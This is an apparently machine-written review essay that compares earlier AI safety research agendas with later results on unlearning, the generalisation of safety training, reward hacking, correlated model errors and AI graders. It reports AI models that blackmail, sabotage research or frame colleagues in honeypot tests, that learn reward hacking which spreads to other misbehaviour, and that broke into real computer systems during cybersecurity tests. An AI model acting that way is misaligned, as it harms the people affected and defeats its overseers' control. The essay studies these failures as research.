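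Anwar and colleagues suggested in one sentence of the survey that developers could pretrain models to make later unlearning easier, which is close to what the detachable experts do. So the survey, with only 200 words on unlearning, was a better guide than the unlearning paper to where the solutions would come from. Neither predicted that gradient ascent, one of the crudest ways to unlearn, would work so much better during pretraining than after it.

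The specific questions in the unlearning paper did turn out to be the testable ones. The recovery attack scored four out of five for specificity, and nearly every group here runs some version of it because it comes with its own measure. The paper's claim of an inherent limit is harder to judge. Unlearning a finished model still fails, as Barez and colleagues said it would, but in these experiments it failed because the knowledge was never removed. They argued that a model would rebuild abilities even if the knowledge were removed. The natural test of that would be a strong model trained on filtered data.

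### Training behaviour that carries over

Two questions about RLHF have had the most attention since 2025. Anwar and colleagues ask in questions 79 and 80 whether safety training generalises beyond the situations it covers. The other question, which grows out of the reward hacking problem in the RLHF paper, is whether a model that learns to exploit a flawed score goes on to misbehave elsewhere.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on the first question at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent in fictional dilemmas, called honeypots, in which it could achieve its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases on average. They considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour had carried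 over from training for other skills, or the safety training had left a gap. They settled on the third explanation. Nearly all of the safety training had been ordinary chat, whereas in the honeypots the model was acting by itself with tools.

The obvious repair was to train on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well. Kutasov and colleagues compared several versions:

| Extra training | Tokens | Misaligned in honeypots |
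|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model refuses the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, and the answers explain the ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite of the answers | 3 million | 19% |

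In the second row, the model was trained on examples that always showed the right action, but it improved only a little. Training on answers that gave reasons worked far better. The advice data worked as well as those answers with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit. Training directly on the honeypots lowered the honeypot score without a matching improvement elsewhere, which is dangerous because it makes the test less able to detect the problem.

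These results quite directly answer question 80, on fine-tuning methods that generalise better, although they count only as work on the same matter. Neither question 80 nor any of the survey's other questions on fine-tuning covers whether training data should include the reasons for an action as well as the action.

In the RLHF paper, Casper and colleagues warn that a reward model can generalise badly beyond the judgements it learned from. This warning correctly anticipated a smaller result in a commercial system. Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing the training examples with the preference model from their RLHF process, which is a reward model. It did worse than a language model with simple instructions to check whether the assistant had avoided the bait. They think the preference model was badly calibrated on what appropriate behaviour looks like in such situations.

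Kutasov and colleagues then worked on the habits left by pretraining. They suspected that where safety training has a gap, a model falls back on what it has read about AI, much of it science fiction. Misbehaviour rose when they gave the AI in the dilemma a name other than Claude, which fits this theory. So they trained the model on documents about Claude's principles and on invented stories of AI systems behaving admirably, none of them specifically about blackmail. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. This bears on the survey's question 77, on how far fine-tuning can change what pretraining has set.

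They do not believe any of this would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

#### Whether cheating spreads

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned reward hacking in the company's real training environments became misaligned in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own version of the experiment and published the code and some of the models in March 2026. Their title claims only "some" emergent misalignment. A reader of their post noted that rates were low on every test except one, in which the model could frame a colleague, and that the error bars were fairly wide. The reader also pointed out that average misalignment was highest when a prompt invited the model to hack during training, whereas Anthropic had found that such permission reduces misalignment. It seems that learning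 to reward hack can lead to other misalignment, and that how much depends on details nobody has identified.

In their RLHF paper, Casper and colleagues describe reward hacking as a policy scoring well on the wrong objective. They did not foresee that it could spread to other behavior. A policy that learns to cheat on programming tests and is then more willing to frame a colleague has failed in a different and more worrying way.

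Removing bad examples from training data works for hazardous knowledge but often fails for behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied Google's Gemini models, which learn partly from answers that an earlier "teacher" model wrote. For two of the three unwanted traits they examined, blackmail in a contrived dilemma and confusion about dates, dropping a small set of prompts from the training data did not remove the trait, but getting a different teacher to answer the same prompts did. O'Brien and colleagues had noticed a similar contrast between their own success with filtering and other groups' failure to filter out toxic language. They suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on any particular fact.

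Barez and colleagues had already warned that removing selected knowledge can't reliably change a model's values. Their dedicated paper on unlearning best predicted a result about behaviour that neither the survey nor the RLHF paper had foreseen.

#### Measurable failures and unexpected ones

Specific targets made a large difference in this area. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search the literature, propose training methods and test them on a target model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The researchers chose ten failures that already had public benchmarks, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents' best methods reduced each failure and carried over to a benchmark they had not trained on, to longer behavioural audits and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight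 experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse. The measure and the comparison for such failures were settled in advance, and these are the details that the survey's questions on fine-tuning most often omit or leave to the discussion.

Some failures have no benchmark. In 2026, for example, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error had connected them to the internet. That September, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company found that the biased reasoning behind the incidents was less common in newer models, and thinks better training environments are the likely cause. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

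In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The encouraging results on advice and stories had come from the same company seven months earlier. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct training generalised worst. But researchers seem to have to search for the good results one dataset at a time. Lindsey adds that checking is becoming harder, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

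The RLHF paper's "fundamental" labels have held up on both questions. Reward hacking persists, and no amount of training data has covered every situation a deployed model meets. But the labels were easy to defend because they rule out only a complete solution. They were more useful as advice to look outside RLHF, because the documents, stories and reasoned answers that helped most at Anthropic all came from outside it.

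### Different models, same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues published a good measurement of correlated failure in June 2025. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the paper counts only questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measures how often their wrong answers matched.

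On the smaller leaderboard, Helm, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question there has three wrong options, so random choice among them would give 33%. On the larger leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the finding, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two careful people might choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

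Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often when both were wrong. More accurate models did too, and on Helm accuracy mattered more than company. The average pair there gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions both models got wrong. The researchers estimated that this rate would be about 2 percentage points higher for a pair from the same company, and about 13 points higher for a pair in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. So the most accurate models tended to make the same errors even when different companies built them.

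This weakens the case for diversifying the models, the remedy that Hammond and colleagues put first. Buying from several suppliers would largely solve correlated failure if shared base models were its whole cause. Kim and colleagues work on the same subject but cite neither document. Their measurement bears more directly on the multi-agent report's advice than on the survey's question 57, which is whether a particular kind of diversity training makes agents fail less alike. That question got full marks for specificity, but the measurement doesn't answer it. The measurement was easy because the answers were already public, whereas testing question 57 would require someone to train the agents first.

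Kim and colleagues examined what the correlation could mean for job applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a market in which every employer interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, the share was around 20%, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

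The simulation also produced a result not anticipated in either document. When each employer could hire one person and applicants could choose between offers, applicants got jobs they ranked higher if every employer used the same model. The favoured applicants received several offers and could pick. Employers fared worst, because they were less likely to hire the best candidates if they all relied on one model. Both documents treat correlated judgement as a danger to the whole system, but this simulation suggests that it can harm some parties while others gain.

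#### Groups that vote and models that judge

Voting is about the simplest way for models to work together. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority of them would be right more than 99% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of voting with 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the ones that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often won the vote.

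This bears on the survey's question 58, whether groups have abilities that a single agent lacks. For voting on legal questions, the answer is no. That answer shouldn't be extended to other kinds of group work, because the models answered separately and could not argue, divide up the work or check each other's sources. Question 55, on adapting cooperative games for language models, covers whether agents that can do those things will cooperate, and measurements of shared errors don't answer it.

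Shared errors also weaken the common safety practice of using one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues tested what happens when a model's own answers serve as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company. Each judge also underrated models more accurate than itself. Hammond and colleagues warn that safety schemes in which AI systems check one another could fail if the systems collude, and they list correlated failures as a separate implication for safety. The grading experiment connects the two points, since a checker with the same blind spots as the model it checks will let errors through even without collusion. The finding about accurate models suggests that this will get worse as models improve.
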